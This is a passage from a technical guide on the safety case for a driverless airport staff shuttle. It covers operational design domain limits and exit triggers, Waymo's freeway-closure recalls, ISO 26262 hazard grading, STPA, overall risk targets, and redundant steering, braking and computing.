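| Aircraft crossing | Current clearance, no aircraft approaching, and space to leave on the far side | Airport signal plus the shuttle's own sensors | Before entering |
| Traffic | Trained airside drivers who must give way to the shuttle | Airport driving rules and permits | Whenever the rules change |
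| Temporary works | None in the lane | Works notices plus on-board detection of cones and barriers | Before departure, then while driving |
| Connectivity | Working link to the control centre | Regular test messages | While driving |

A condition can be permanently excluded from the operational design domain (ODD) only if it can't develop on its own. Steep hills are fixed features, so a survey and a locked map are enough to keep the vehicle off them. Ice can form overnight, so excluding it from the ODD has no effect unless a person or a system checks for it.

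The choice of detector matters as much as the wind limit. For example, a roof wind gauge registers jet blast only once the shuttle is in it. Wind force grows with the square of wind speed, so a 30 m/s blast pushes four times as hard as a 15 m/s gust, which is the shuttle's limit. The shuttle must therefore receive a warning about the engine before it reaches the blast, and wait.

Limits can also depend on the state of the vehicle. HORIBA MIRA expects some systems to have several ODDs, each with a list of equipment that must be working. For instance, if one lidar fails, the shuttle might be allowed to drive only in dry weather and at no more than half its normal speed.

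### Leaving the ODD, step by step

If tests have shown that the shuttle drives safely in rain of up to 30 mm/h, it has to start its response before the rain reaches that rate, because the rain may get heavier while the shuttle looks for somewhere to stop.

The gauge averages over one minute, so in steadily building rain its reading lags by half a minute. It may also read 10% low. The shuttle mustn't stop on the aircraft crossing, and the longest stretch without a permitted stopping place takes it one minute to drive. If the airport's weather records show rain building by at most 5 mm/h each minute, it can grow by 7.5 mm/h over that minute and a half. The trigger reading T must then satisfy

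T / 0.9 + 7.5 ≤ 30

so T can be at most 20.25 mm/h. The table rounds this to 20, which means that a third of the tested range goes on margin.

The 5 mm/h figure is the weakest number here because a tropical cloudburst can build much faster. The lidar check partly addresses this. The shuttle stores the positions of certain poles along the route, and if it stops detecting them at the expected distance, its sensors are working poorly, whatever the gauge reads. The control centre can also hold the shuttle at a stop when weather radar shows a storm approaching.

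At the trigger, the shuttle slows down, drives to the next permitted stopping place and carries out its stopping manoeuvre. The ODD should specify this response, because a vehicle can detect a problem and still keep driving. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, detected possibly impassable flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going, according to the company's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo narrowed its operating conditions the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads that were likely to flood.

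The shuttle should not set off again as soon as the gauge drops to 19 mm/h, or it would stop and start repeatedly on a showery day. A sensible rule is to wait until the rain has stayed below 15 mm/h for ten minutes. A remote operator may then authorise the restart after checking the cabin and the road by camera, but cannot raise the limit. If the gauge and the lidar check disagreed, or the shuttle drove on in rain above 30 mm/h, the airport's duty safety manager decides whether to restart, since the vehicle may be at fault.

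### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

In early November 2026, three Waymo robotaxis drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. From 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* said this was because the cars had repeatedly entered work zones where people and equipment were present. Another Waymo car's attempt to get round a police traffic break also contributed to the order.

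Similar incidents had happened earlier. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, gives two possible reasons for the May incidents. The software either gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo updated the software on all its driverless cars by the end of June and resumed freeway driving.

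Waymo's vehicles began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company attributed the problem to "unusual circumstances" and was still working on a permanent remedy.

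HORIBA MIRA calls a vehicle's actual surroundings at a given moment its "current operating domain". The cars were allowed to use the freeway as mapped, but it had become a construction site, and they carried on as if it hadn't changed. A more current map might have helped in Phoenix, where the closures were planned, and Waymo did improve its handling of planned works. But Waymo didn't name an outdated map as the cause in its filing, and in May the cones were there for the cars to detect.

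This is why the shuttle's entry for temporary works has two detectors. A works notice can stop the shuttle before it sets out, and on-board recognition covers works for which the contractor forgot to send a notice. Either should be enough to stop the shuttle, even if the other indicates a clear road. At 20 km/h the shuttle can usually just stop, which is simpler than responding to a closed lane at freeway speed, where the surrounding traffic must also be taken into account.

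The most worrying part of the case is that the problem returned after a software fix. A supplier who repairs an ODD-exit fault should have to show that the repair works on closures the engineers had not seen when they wrote it. California has set a similar condition. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the regulator wants proof of reliable detection and response before it reopens the freeways to Waymo.

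### How narrow to make it

A narrow ODD makes the safety case easier to argue. If it excludes ice, fog and public roads, the supplier has fewer hazards to analyse and fewer combinations to test. But it also keeps the shuttle out of service more often. If the shuttle had ten independent limits, each satisfied 99% of the time, all ten would hold only 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of the time, and the shuttle would be out of service for about 69 minutes in a 12-hour day. Real limits are not independent, since rain and wind often arrive together, so the loss would probably be smaller, but it would also be concentrated on days of bad weather, when workers least want to walk.

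Those are also the days when someone will want to override the limit. A remote operator with fourteen late workers on the line and a gauge showing 21 mm/h knows that the shuttle can probably cope. The operator is usually right, and each uneventful override makes the next one easier, until the shuttle no longer keeps to the limit that the safety case relies on. Unplanned stops also carry some risk, because a shuttle standing on a service road forces other vehicles to go round it.

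Waymo could take its cars off freeways and still carry passengers on city streets. A shuttle with a single 2 km route has no alternative road, so the airport needs a replacement service with a human driver for the hours outside the ODD. It should arrange this before launch, because having a bus available removes most of the pressure to override the ODD limits.

On balance, it is better to start with a narrow ODD and widen it as test evidence supports doing so. One way to widen it is to let the vehicle drive more slowly in heavier rain, provided that engineers have tested that mode too. The airport should log every stop and every override request. If one limit causes most of them, that limit is the first candidate for more testing.

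### What the standards require

The UN rules require a description of the ODD but let the manufacturer set its limits. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the January draft of the global regulation, lists geographic limits, road characteristics, weather and lighting, and other road users among the required contents. The accompanying guidance adds explanations and examples but no new obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A proposed change to the guidance, summarised under UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, replaces "the ADS" with "an ADS feature" in the text about leaving the ODD. A shuttle that drives a route and also parks itself in a depot could therefore need a separate ODD for each function.

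EU Regulation 2022/1426 has stricter detection requirements. The manufacturer must set measurable boundaries for the operational design domain, and the automated driving system must recognise when the vehicle is outside them and anticipate when it is about to leave them.

Among the voluntary standards, ISO 22737 requires an ODD that includes route, lighting, weather, road condition and connectivity, but sets a number only for speed. UL 4600 calls for the safety case to address how the vehicle detects and handles leaving the ODD. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, relies on marked zones with their own speed and clearance rules. None of these documents gives a maximum rainfall, gust or fog density for a shuttle, so a supplier who quotes one should be able to produce the test that supports it.

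## Identifying hazards and setting the risk target

A hazard analysis identifies the ways the shuttle could hurt someone within its operational design domain (ODD) and grades how rigorously the design must prevent each one. The overall safety target is a separate decision, and the standards leave much of it to the supplier and the site operator.

### From hazard to grade

Under ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for electrical and electronic faults, engineers start with hazards at the level of the whole vehicle. For example, unintended steering is a hazard, and a cracked solder joint is one possible cause. This keeps the list of hazards short and independent of the design. HORIBA MIRA divides its list for low-speed vehicles into collisions and direct harm to passengers. The second group includes hard braking, moving doors, electric shock and fire, as well as medical emergencies and assaults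 on board, which an analysis of faults alone would miss.

The engineers then combine each hazard with the operating situations in the ODD. A shuttle that leaves its lane may hurt nobody on an empty stretch, but it could kill someone if it does so beside a group of workers on foot. The engineers give each combination three ratings.

| Rating | What it measures | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly someone could be hurt | S0 (no injury) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal) |
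| Exposure | How much of the operating time the situation takes up | E0 (almost never) to E4 (over 10%); E2 is under 1% and E3 is 1–10% |
| Controllability | Whether the people involved can avoid the harm | C0 (generally), C1 (at least 99% can), C2 (at least 90%), C3 (fewer than 90%) |

The standard's lookup table is equivalent to adding the three digits. A total of 10 gives automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) D, the strictest grade, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total, or a zero in any rating, gives QM, for "quality management", meaning ordinary quality control is enough. The engineers then write a safety goal for each hazard, such as "the shuttle shall not leave its lane", and give the goal the highest grade the hazard received in any situation.

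### What changes without a driver

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) defines controllability as the ability of an average driver, in a suitable condition, to avoid the harm. According to the paper, the rating is expected to rise to C3 in general for automation at level 3 or above, because the person on board may be unable to drive.

Manufacturers rarely publish their hazard analyses, but *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) contains a complete one for a truck that shields roadworks on German motorways. The truck follows the work crew along the hard shoulder at up to 12 km/h with nobody on board, but a person drives it to the site, so the analysis covers both unmanned and manual operation.

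With a driver, unintended acceleration is rated S3, E4 and C0, which makes it QM. Controllability is C0 because the driver brakes intuitively. Without a driver it becomes C3, and the same hazard is ASIL D. Unintended steering is already ASIL D with a driver, because in the steering supplier's experience nobody can correct a full steering angle caused by a fault. Removing the driver therefore mainly affects the ratings of hazards that drivers are good at handling.

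Even without a driver, other people can sometimes avoid a collision. Stolte and colleagues rate failure to react to an obstacle on the hard shoulder as QM, partly because a person on foot can step out of the way of such a slow truck. A worker riding in a shuttle can't do that, and Stolte and colleagues add that controllability is generally very low at level 4 with passengers on board.

### Two hazards rated for the shuttle

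The ratings below assume that workers walk close to the lane during 15% of the shuttle's driving time.

| Hazard and situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering fails on a stretch with workers beside the lane | S3: a small bus can crush someone at 20 km/h | E4 | C3: they have about a second and a half | D |
| The same, after fencing cuts such stretches to under 1% of driving time | S3 | E2 | C3 | B |
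| Shuttle accelerates into a slow tractor ahead | S1: seated passengers, small difference in speed | E4 | C3 | B |
| Shuttle pulls away while a worker is boarding with a tool case | S3: the worker can fall under a wheel | E4 | C3 | D |

Both goals therefore get ASIL D. Unintended acceleration is most dangerous at a stop, where a driver would have had a foot on the brake.

The fence in the second row lowers the steering grade by two steps, which could save a lot of engineering work. The grade then depends on the fence, so the safety case has to cover who repairs it. An assessor should also check whether an analyst has lowered a grade without reducing the risk, by splitting a situation into narrow cases. "Beside workers, on a bend, in the rain" might take up less than 1% of the time, and so might every other case, although together they make up the 15%.

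The other ratings are debatable too. Someone could rate the boarding accident S2, which would give ASIL C. Stolte's team based severity and controllability purely on expert judgement and needed several rounds to agree. Changing each rating by one class would show which grades depend on a single opinion.

ISO 26262 does not let the analyst count the vehicle's own safety mechanisms at this stage. If the emergency brake counted as "control", the steering would get a low grade because of it, and nothing in the analysis would then require the brake to be reliable.

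*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures to compensate for the absence of a driver. Three of its six authors work for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. "Transferability" is the vehicle's ability to hand control to a fallback mechanism in time, and "predictability" is how well people nearby can anticipate its movements. Transferability has four classes, from T0 (seamless) to T3 (none). Engineers compare the class the vehicle was designed to achieve with the class that tests support in a particular place. For example, if a tractor is parked in a lay-by, a shuttle designed to pull in there can only stop in its lane. The safety case should report that difference. But the proposal treats transferability as part of controllability, so a supplier who used it to lower the initial ASIL would repeat the circular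 reasoning about the brake.

Splitting a safety goal is a better way to reduce the burden. Stolte and colleagues first assigned ASIL D to keeping the truck on the hard shoulder, which put high demands on its cameras, software and steering. They then added a goal that limits how far the steering can turn in automated mode, so that a wrong command moves the truck into the next lane slowly enough for other drivers to react. This let them assign ASIL D to the steering limit and lower lane-keeping to ASIL B. The approach suits a motorway better than an apron. Even at a sideways drift of 0.4 m/s, the shuttle would use up its 0.7 m of spare lane in 1.75 seconds, which gives someone walking with their back to it little time to react.

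### AWARD's safety goals

AWARD's engineers wrote 37 safety goals for their four freight vehicles. Kivikangas and colleagues list the goals with their grades and the safety concept (the set of protective functions) that covers each one. The table groups the goals and shows the grades that apply to the airport baggage tractor.

| Hazard | Baggage tractor | All four vehicles | Safety concept |
|---|---|---|---|
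| Hitting a static object | A; B in a tunnel | A to C | Collision avoidance |
| Hitting a pedestrian | C | C | Collision avoidance |
| Hitting another vehicle | A | QM to C | Collision avoidance |
| Leaving the lane | C | C to D | Trajectory following |
| Crossing an intersection wrongly | A | A to D | Intersection crossing |
| Braking unexpectedly | A | A to C | Collision avoidance |
| Leaving the lane or hitting a pedestrian at a ramp | C | C | Trajectory following; collision avoidance |
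| Uncoupling the trailer while driving | B; D on a public road | B to D | Dropped |
| Passing an obstacle wrongly | A | A to C | Dropped |
| Failing to stop or reach a safe zone in an emergency | A | A | Dropped |

Each concept takes the highest grade among its goals, so collision avoidance must meet ASIL C and trajectory following ASIL D. The coverage table is meant to show that every goal has a concept, but it mistakenly includes a fourth pedestrian goal, SG02-4, that is not in the list of goals. A goal that no concept covers would be a more dangerous error. A simple script that compares the table with the list would find both kinds of error.

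AWARD dropped six safety goals, including the two on emergency stops, after its use cases changed. Its vehicles still had safety drivers for the next round of trials. A shuttle without a safety driver needs those two goals. It also needs goals for its passengers, because AWARD's freight vehicles carried none.

AWARD rated hitting a pedestrian at 10 km/h as ASIL C, while Stolte's team rated a similar failure at a similar speed as QM. Exposure probably explains much of the difference. Obstacles appear on a motorway hard shoulder about once a week, whereas people cross a freight yard all day. A supplier reusing a hazard analysis from another site should therefore redo the exposure ratings before relying on the grades.

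### Hazards with nothing broken

During AWARD's tests, several vehicles detected heavy rain as small obstacles and made emergency stops, although no component had failed. On the shuttle, a stop like this could throw a standing worker to the floor.

ISO 21448 traces the hazards it covers to inadequate specification or inadequate performance (ISO, 2022, introduction). An inadequate specification leaves something out, such as a worker kneeling beside a wheel. Performance is inadequate when the technology can't meet a correct specification, for example because spray shortens a lidar's range.

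Under ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions, such as heavy rain, wet reflective jackets or low sun, and assess whether the resulting behaviour could hurt someone. They then change the design, narrow the ODD or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must deal with known scenarios and argue that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. The standard assigns no ASIL and gives no figure for "low enough", so the supplier must set and defend its own acceptance criterion. Mechanical failures, such as a snapped steering arm, and cyberattacks fall outside both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so they need separate analyses.

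### Hazards between vehicle, site and control centre

Some accidents happen because two parties misunderstand each other, even though each is working correctly. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed, is a method for identifying how such accidents could happen. It treats safety as a control problem. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), the controllers can be people, teams or computer programs, so one diagram can include an apron controller, a remote operator and the automated driving system (ADS).

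The analysis has four stages, shown here for the shuttle's aircraft crossing:

1. The team names the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. Here the loss is a collision with an aircraft, and the hazard is a shuttle on the crossing as an aircraft approaches.
2. It draws who controls what. The apron controller clears the shuttle to cross, the ADS drives, and the remote operator can hold it.
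3. It asks how each instruction could be unsafe. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies the method in a hospital, lists the usual ways: someone gives the instruction when they should not, omits it, gives it too early or too late, or keeps it up for the wrong length of time.
4. It works out how each unsafe instruction could come about.

Suppose the controller clears the shuttle to cross, but the shuttle waits 40 seconds because a worker is standing in front of it. The controller assumes the shuttle has crossed and releases the aircraft. When the worker moves, the shuttle still holds its clearance and drives onto the crossing, even though every part of the system has worked as designed.

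The sample ODD requires a "current clearance" but does not define "current"; STPA supplies the rule. If the crossing is 40 m wide and the shuttle is 6 m long and accelerates at 1 m/s², the shuttle needs about 11 seconds to clear the crossing from a standstill. A clearance could expire if the shuttle has not entered within five seconds. The controller would hold the aircraft until the shuttle reports that it is clear, which should take no more than about 16 seconds.

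The diagram should also include passengers. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) treats the occupants of a level 4 vehicle as part of the system and other road users as part of its environment. Workers can press an emergency stop or hold a door open, and either action could be unsafe on the crossing. STPA is good at finding hazards like these but does not rank them, so it complements the ASIL ratings but cannot replace them.

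### Why ASIL and performance levels do not convert

ISO 3691-4 takes its performance levels (PLs) from another machinery standard, ISO 13849-1. PLs and ASILs both have associated hourly failure rates, so the two scales look interchangeable.

| Grade | Dangerous hardware failures per hour |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | Below 1 in 100 million |
| ASIL B and C | Below 1 in 10 million |
| ASIL A | No target |
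| PL e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| PL d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| PL c | 1 to 3 in 1 million |
| PL b | 3 to 10 in 1 million |
| PL a | 10 to 100 in 1 million |

A fleet of 200 shuttles, each running 12 hours a day, operates for 876,000 hours a year. At the weak end of PL d, a given safety function would fail dangerously about 0.9 times a year across the fleet. At the ASIL D limit, it would do so about once in 114 years. Steering suppliers aim for the ASIL D limit of ten failures per billion hours, which Nexteer (2023), for instance, associates with levels 4 and 5.

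It is still wrong to read PL e as "roughly ASIL C". The ASIL figure covers random hardware failures that would violate a safety goal, totalled across every part of the system that contributes. A performance level applies to one safety function, such as stopping when a scanner detects a person, so several PL d functions in a chain can have a combined failure rate worse than PL d. The ratings behind the grades also differ, because the machinery method has only two classes each for severity, exposure and the chance of avoiding harm. Most importantly, the failure rate is a small part of either grade. ASIL D also requires strict methods for specifying, writing and testing software, and a low hardware failure rate is no evidence that anyone followed them.

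TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) reports that the 2020 edition of the machinery standard requires PL d for brake control and for detecting people, and PL b for the parking brake, but sets no level for steering. The shuttle needs a high grade there. The 2020 edition also doesn't cover people who step sideways into the truck's path. The 2023 edition has no safety requirements for towed trailers (ISO, 2023), which matters for baggage tractors. The new guideline on steer-by-wire, ISO 19725, is little help because it covers only manual driving with a person holding the wheel (ISO, 2026). The shuttle's steering grade therefore has to come from its own hazard analysis.

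If a supplier offers a PL d scanner for an ASIL C goal, the safety case should use the scanner's failure data and development records to show that it meets the ASIL C requirements. A second, independent sensor may make up for any shortfall against those requirements.

### Three overall targets

Each ASIL applies to one hazard, so a shuttle could meet every ASIL and still injure too many people. Regulators and developers use three main targets for total risk.

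The usual engineering target is *no unreasonable risk*. Critics say this settles nothing, since everyone opposes unreasonable risk. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) found that UN Regulation 157, for level 3 cars, and the EU's level 4 regulation define "unreasonable" risk without defining risk or safety. They also warn that the public may hear "safe" as "free of risk", which no vehicle can be. Defenders of the target reply that a single numerical limit could not suit both an empty service road and a crowded terminal forecourt. HORIBA MIRA rejects a universal threshold for this reason and wants a separate safety argument for each system and deployment. This is fair only if the supplier writes down its criterion before it sees the test results.

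The standard of "at least a competent and careful human driver" is easier to picture than freedom from unreasonable risk, and the draft global regulation combined the two, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. But nobody can measure this driver directly. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance, summarised by UNECE, that would accept different approaches, including a model of a reference driver and rules of behaviour.

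Comparing an ADS with a human driver can also measure the wrong skill. AWARD's baggage tractor began slowing about 0.3 seconds after detecting a hazard, compared with roughly one second for a person. However, Kivikangas and colleagues point out that people often anticipate danger earlier, while the tractor reacts only when something enters its safety zone. An ADS can also make mistakes that no careful driver would, such as braking hard for rain. Supporters of the human-driver standard reply that it at least gives testers something to check in each scenario and requires more than an average driver achieves. The standard works best as a minimum for each situation, alongside a separate limit on failures specific to the machine.

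*Fewer harms than today's drivers*, or a "positive risk balance", has the strongest moral appeal, because it counts injuries. An industry guide that BMW Group published sets out methods for demonstrating it at levels 3 and 4. But airports have few serious accidents to compare with, so the difference is hard to show statistically. Total injuries can also fall while one group's injuries rise. Suppose an airport's staff buses now injure ten people a year, two of them passengers, and driverless shuttles would injure seven, four of them passengers. Total injuries would fall by 30%, but passenger injuries would double.

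### When the riders are employees

Staff who ride in these vehicles are at work. A robotaxi customer can choose another taxi, but a worker whose only staff bus is driverless has little choice, and the employer or the airport keeps most of the money saved on drivers. This weakens any argument that the riders have accepted the risk.

Airports can reply that staff already face risks from human drivers, that the same workers are safer on foot if the shuttles hit fewer people, and that an employer can train its riders in a way no taxi firm can. These are good points, but they justify shifting some risk only if the airport first removes the risks it can remove at little cost. British workplace law, for instance, requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, however the shuttles compare with human drivers. If a sensor that keeps the shuttle still until everyone is seated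 costs little, the airport should fit it even if the shuttle already has a better record than the old bus.

For the illustrative shuttle, a defensible target would have three parts. The shuttle should perform at least as well as a competent and careful airside driver in every situation in its ODD. Neither its passengers nor the people around it should face more risk than they do now. The airport should keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. Workers' safety representatives should see this target, and the injury figures behind it, before the airport approves it.

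## Designing back-ups for steering, braking, power and computing

The shuttle's steering must meet ASIL D, which allows less than one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours. A single electronic steering system might fail once in 100,000 hours, which is a thousand times too often. The shuttle therefore needs a second system that can take over while the vehicle is moving.

### Why a moving shuttle cannot simply switch off

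Many factory machines respond to a fault by cutting the power and stopping, but the shuttle has to keep steering until it stops. At 20 km/h, stopping takes almost two seconds and about 5 m, even with firm braking at 3 m/s². If the power went off, nothing would hold the front wheels straight, and brakes that need electricity to clamp would not work.

Propulsion does not need a back-up, because a shuttle whose drive motor fails coasts until the brakes stop it. The BMW design in *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) therefore duplicates the brakes and power steering but has only one drive unit.

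Engineers describe these differences with three terms that suppliers use loosely. ISO 26262 defines none of them, and Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that published definitions conflict. They propose these meanings:

- A *fail-operational* system keeps working after a fault, with at least its normal performance.
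- A *fail-degraded* system keeps working safely, but with less than its normal performance.
- A *fail-safe* system stops doing its job and goes into a defined, safe condition.

A term such as "fail-operational" applies to a particular fault or combination of faults. A claim of "fail-operational steering" in a brochure therefore means little until the supplier lists the faults it covers.

Stolte and Ackermann's team give the example of two electric motors that move the same steering rack, the bar that turns the front wheels. If motor A stops producing force but still moves freely, it is fail-safe, but the classification of the whole steering system depends on motor B. Suppose the loaded shuttle needs 3 kN of force to turn its wheels at a standstill and 1.5 kN when rolling. If each motor can produce 3 kN, the steering is fail-operational. If each can produce only 2 kN, it is fail-degraded,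 because motor B can steer a rolling shuttle but not a stationary one. If motor A seizes instead, motor B may not be able to move the rack at all.

Software that plans the stop must allow for the weaker steering. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, describes one method that does so, but finds that most methods assume ideal fault detection, actuators and communication.

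### A fail-over, step by step

Suppose a transistor in motor A's controller fails and the motor turns the front wheels left, so that the shuttle begins to follow a curve of 20 m radius. Its nose, 5 m ahead of the rear axle, moves sideways fastest. The front corner crosses the 0.7 m of spare lane in about 0.4 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds when the shuttle drifts at a steady five degrees.

ISO 26262 calls this limit the fault-tolerant time interval, the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism reacts. The standard gives no figure, so the supplier has to calculate one for each hazard. The table shows an illustrative fail-over that fits within the 0.4 seconds.

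| Step | What happens | Complete after | Front corner has moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Motor A starts turning the wheels left | 0 ms | 0 cm |
| Detection | Three readings, 10 ms apart, show that the wheels are not following the command | 30 ms | 4 cm |
| Arbitration | The controllers establish that motor A is at fault and not the angle sensor | 50 ms | 7 cm |
| Switch | A relay disconnects motor A, and motor B takes over | 100 ms | 15 cm |
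| Control regained | Motor B has turned the wheels back | 250 ms | At most 40 cm |

The shuttle then has about 30 cm of lane left in which to straighten up.

Fault detection can easily take too long. *AVD* (2026) describes a remotely driven wheelchair platform whose safety controller treats the main controller as failed after five missed "heartbeats", signals sent every 100 ms. Half a second may be fine for a slow wheelchair, but by then the shuttle's front corner would be almost 20 cm outside its lane. A detector that reacts to a single odd reading may be responding to noise, and every false alarm causes an unplanned stop with passengers on board. Waiting for three bad readings is a compromise, and the supplier should test it with realistic electrical noise.

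### Three ways to arrange the computers

*Dual-channel* designs have two channels, each able to drive the vehicle on its own. In the BMW design, the normal channel is active while the fallback channel, with its own sensors and computer, stays ready. Arbitration between two computers is difficult because when their outputs differ, comparing them does not show which computer is wrong, so each also needs reliable self-diagnosis.

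*Two-out-of-three* designs settle disagreements by majority vote. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, use sensors to show why this is attractive. Their paper describes the safety work behind BMW's first level 3 system, although the numbers in the example are simplified. A camera, a lidar and a radar each watch 1,000 pedestrian encounters and miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. Allowing for the small sample, the team estimates the chances of a miss as p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. The vehicle brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian, so it fails with probability

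p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 in 100,000

Reaching the same estimate by testing the vehicle as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as much data. But the calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. If one encounter in 10,000 caused all three to fail, for example because a worker was wearing dark, wet clothing, that alone would make the vehicle about nine times more likely to fail than the formula predicts. A sample of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such case.

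A third channel makes it easier to identify a faulty one but adds hardware that can fail. If voting requires two healthy channels, losing two during the same short stop is three times as likely as with a dual-channel design, because there are three possible pairs. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (2022) found that two-out-of-four designs were considerably more reliable than two-out-of-three, but that for sensors, going from two-out-of-two to two-out-of-three made only a marginal difference. The study leaves open whether such gains justify the extra hardware.

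*Primary-plus-simple-back-up* designs pair a full driving computer with a much simpler one that can only stop the vehicle. Stolte and Ackermann's team describe a level 4 example called Safe Halt, from the German research project UNICAR*agil*. During normal driving, the main system also produces an emergency path, with a maximum speed for each part, and passes both to Safe Halt so that it can stop the vehicle without planning a route. Simple software is easier to check and less likely to contain the same mistake as the main system. But the emergency path comes from the computer that has just failed, so the back-up must be able to reject a path that is old or obviously wrong.

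These designs also differ in how often they interrupt the trip. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compared several of them in tests where the main channel proposed a dangerous path although no hardware had failed. The single-channel design did not detect the danger, while a basic design with a safety monitor detected it but had to switch to its fallback planner and stop. The paper's own multi-channel design could choose another channel's path and continue.

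How much hardware the shuttle needs depends on what it has to do after a fault. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, modelled a generic level 4 vehicle with 18 main parts, including eight sensors, two computers and two power supplies. Their default policy requires the vehicle to keep driving after losing a sensor, a computer or a power path, but lets it stop if a steering or brake actuator fails. Under this policy, the design failed six checks for adequate sensing on every side of the vehicle. The same hardware passed when the vehicle was allowed to stop after any camera, lidar or radar failure. All the values are synthetic, and the cost model leaves out towing and lost service, so the result shows how the fault policy can affect hardware needs, but not how many sensors to buy.

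| Design | How it finds the faulty channel | After one fault | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-channel | Self-diagnosis in each channel | Can drive on or stop | A wrong diagnosis can hand control to the faulty channel |
| Two-out-of-three | Majority vote | Can drive on or stop | More hardware; a shared error can win the vote |
| Primary plus simple back-up | An independent monitor | Stops | Depends on a stored path; interrupts service |

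A simple back-up computer suits the illustrative shuttle because the route is short, the speed is low and the airport can send a recovery vehicle. Steering needs two motors, each able to steer the loaded vehicle alone, with separate controllers and power supplies. Braking needs two systems that work differently, and one should use springs to apply the brakes if power fails. The spring brake has to act gradually to protect anyone standing.

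### How often both channels fail

Suppose a shuttle has two steering channels, each with its own motor, controller, wiring and power supply, and each channel fails on average once in 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵ per hour). The shuttle can lose both channels in three ways.

1. One channel fails, and the other fails independently during the 30 seconds the shuttle takes to stop. Either can fail first, so the rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × 30/3,600.
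2. The back-up has already failed without anyone noticing, and then the main channel fails. If a check every 12 operating hours finds all hidden faults, each stays hidden for six hours on average. The rate is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × 6.
3. One event disables both. If 2% of a channel's failures have such a common cause, the rate is 0.02 × 10⁻⁵.

| Way of losing both channels | Rate per hour | In a fleet of 200 shuttles |
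|---|---|---|
| Second independent failure during the stop | 1.7 in a trillion | Once in about 700,000 years |
| Hidden fault in the back-up | 6 in 10 billion | Once in about 1,900 years |
| Common cause | 2 in 10 million | Once in about 6 years |

The common-cause rate is more than 300 times the hidden-fault rate and 20 times the ASIL D limit. A third identical channel would not help if the same events disabled it too. To get below the limit, the supplier would have to cut the shared portion from 2% to less than 0.1%, or make the channels themselves much more reliable.

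The 2% is an assumption. The scoring method in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, gives values from about 0.5% to 10%, and even the lowest would leave the shuttle five times over the limit. ISO 26262 requires engineers to analyse common causes but gives no percentage. A supplier who presents only the first row of the table leaves out the most likely ways for the steering to fail.

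The hidden-fault rate depends heavily on what share of back-up faults the check finds. If the 12-hourly check finds only 90% of them and the rest stay hidden until an annual service, the missed faults alone give a rate of about 2 in 100 million, twice the ASIL D limit.

### Where the shared causes are

| Shared cause | How it could disable both steering channels | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
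| Power | One converter sends too high a voltage to both motor controllers | Separate batteries and converters, each with voltage protection |
| Connectors | Both cables pass through one plug, which vibration loosens | Separate plugs and cable routes |
| Software | Both controllers run the same code and make the same error | A simple, differently designed controller for the back-up |
| Water | Both controllers sit at the lowest point of the chassis | Separate, sealed compartments at different heights |
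| Maintenance | A technician fits the same wrong part to both | Work on one channel at a time, with a test in between |

Separating the channels adds batteries, seals and plugs that can fail, and two software teams can still make the same mistake if they work from the same faulty specification. The channels also still share some parts. A stone jammed in the steering rack would stop both motors, so the mechanical parts need strong construction and regular inspection. *AVD* identifies the power supply, wiring and safety controller as shared weak points on its prototype.

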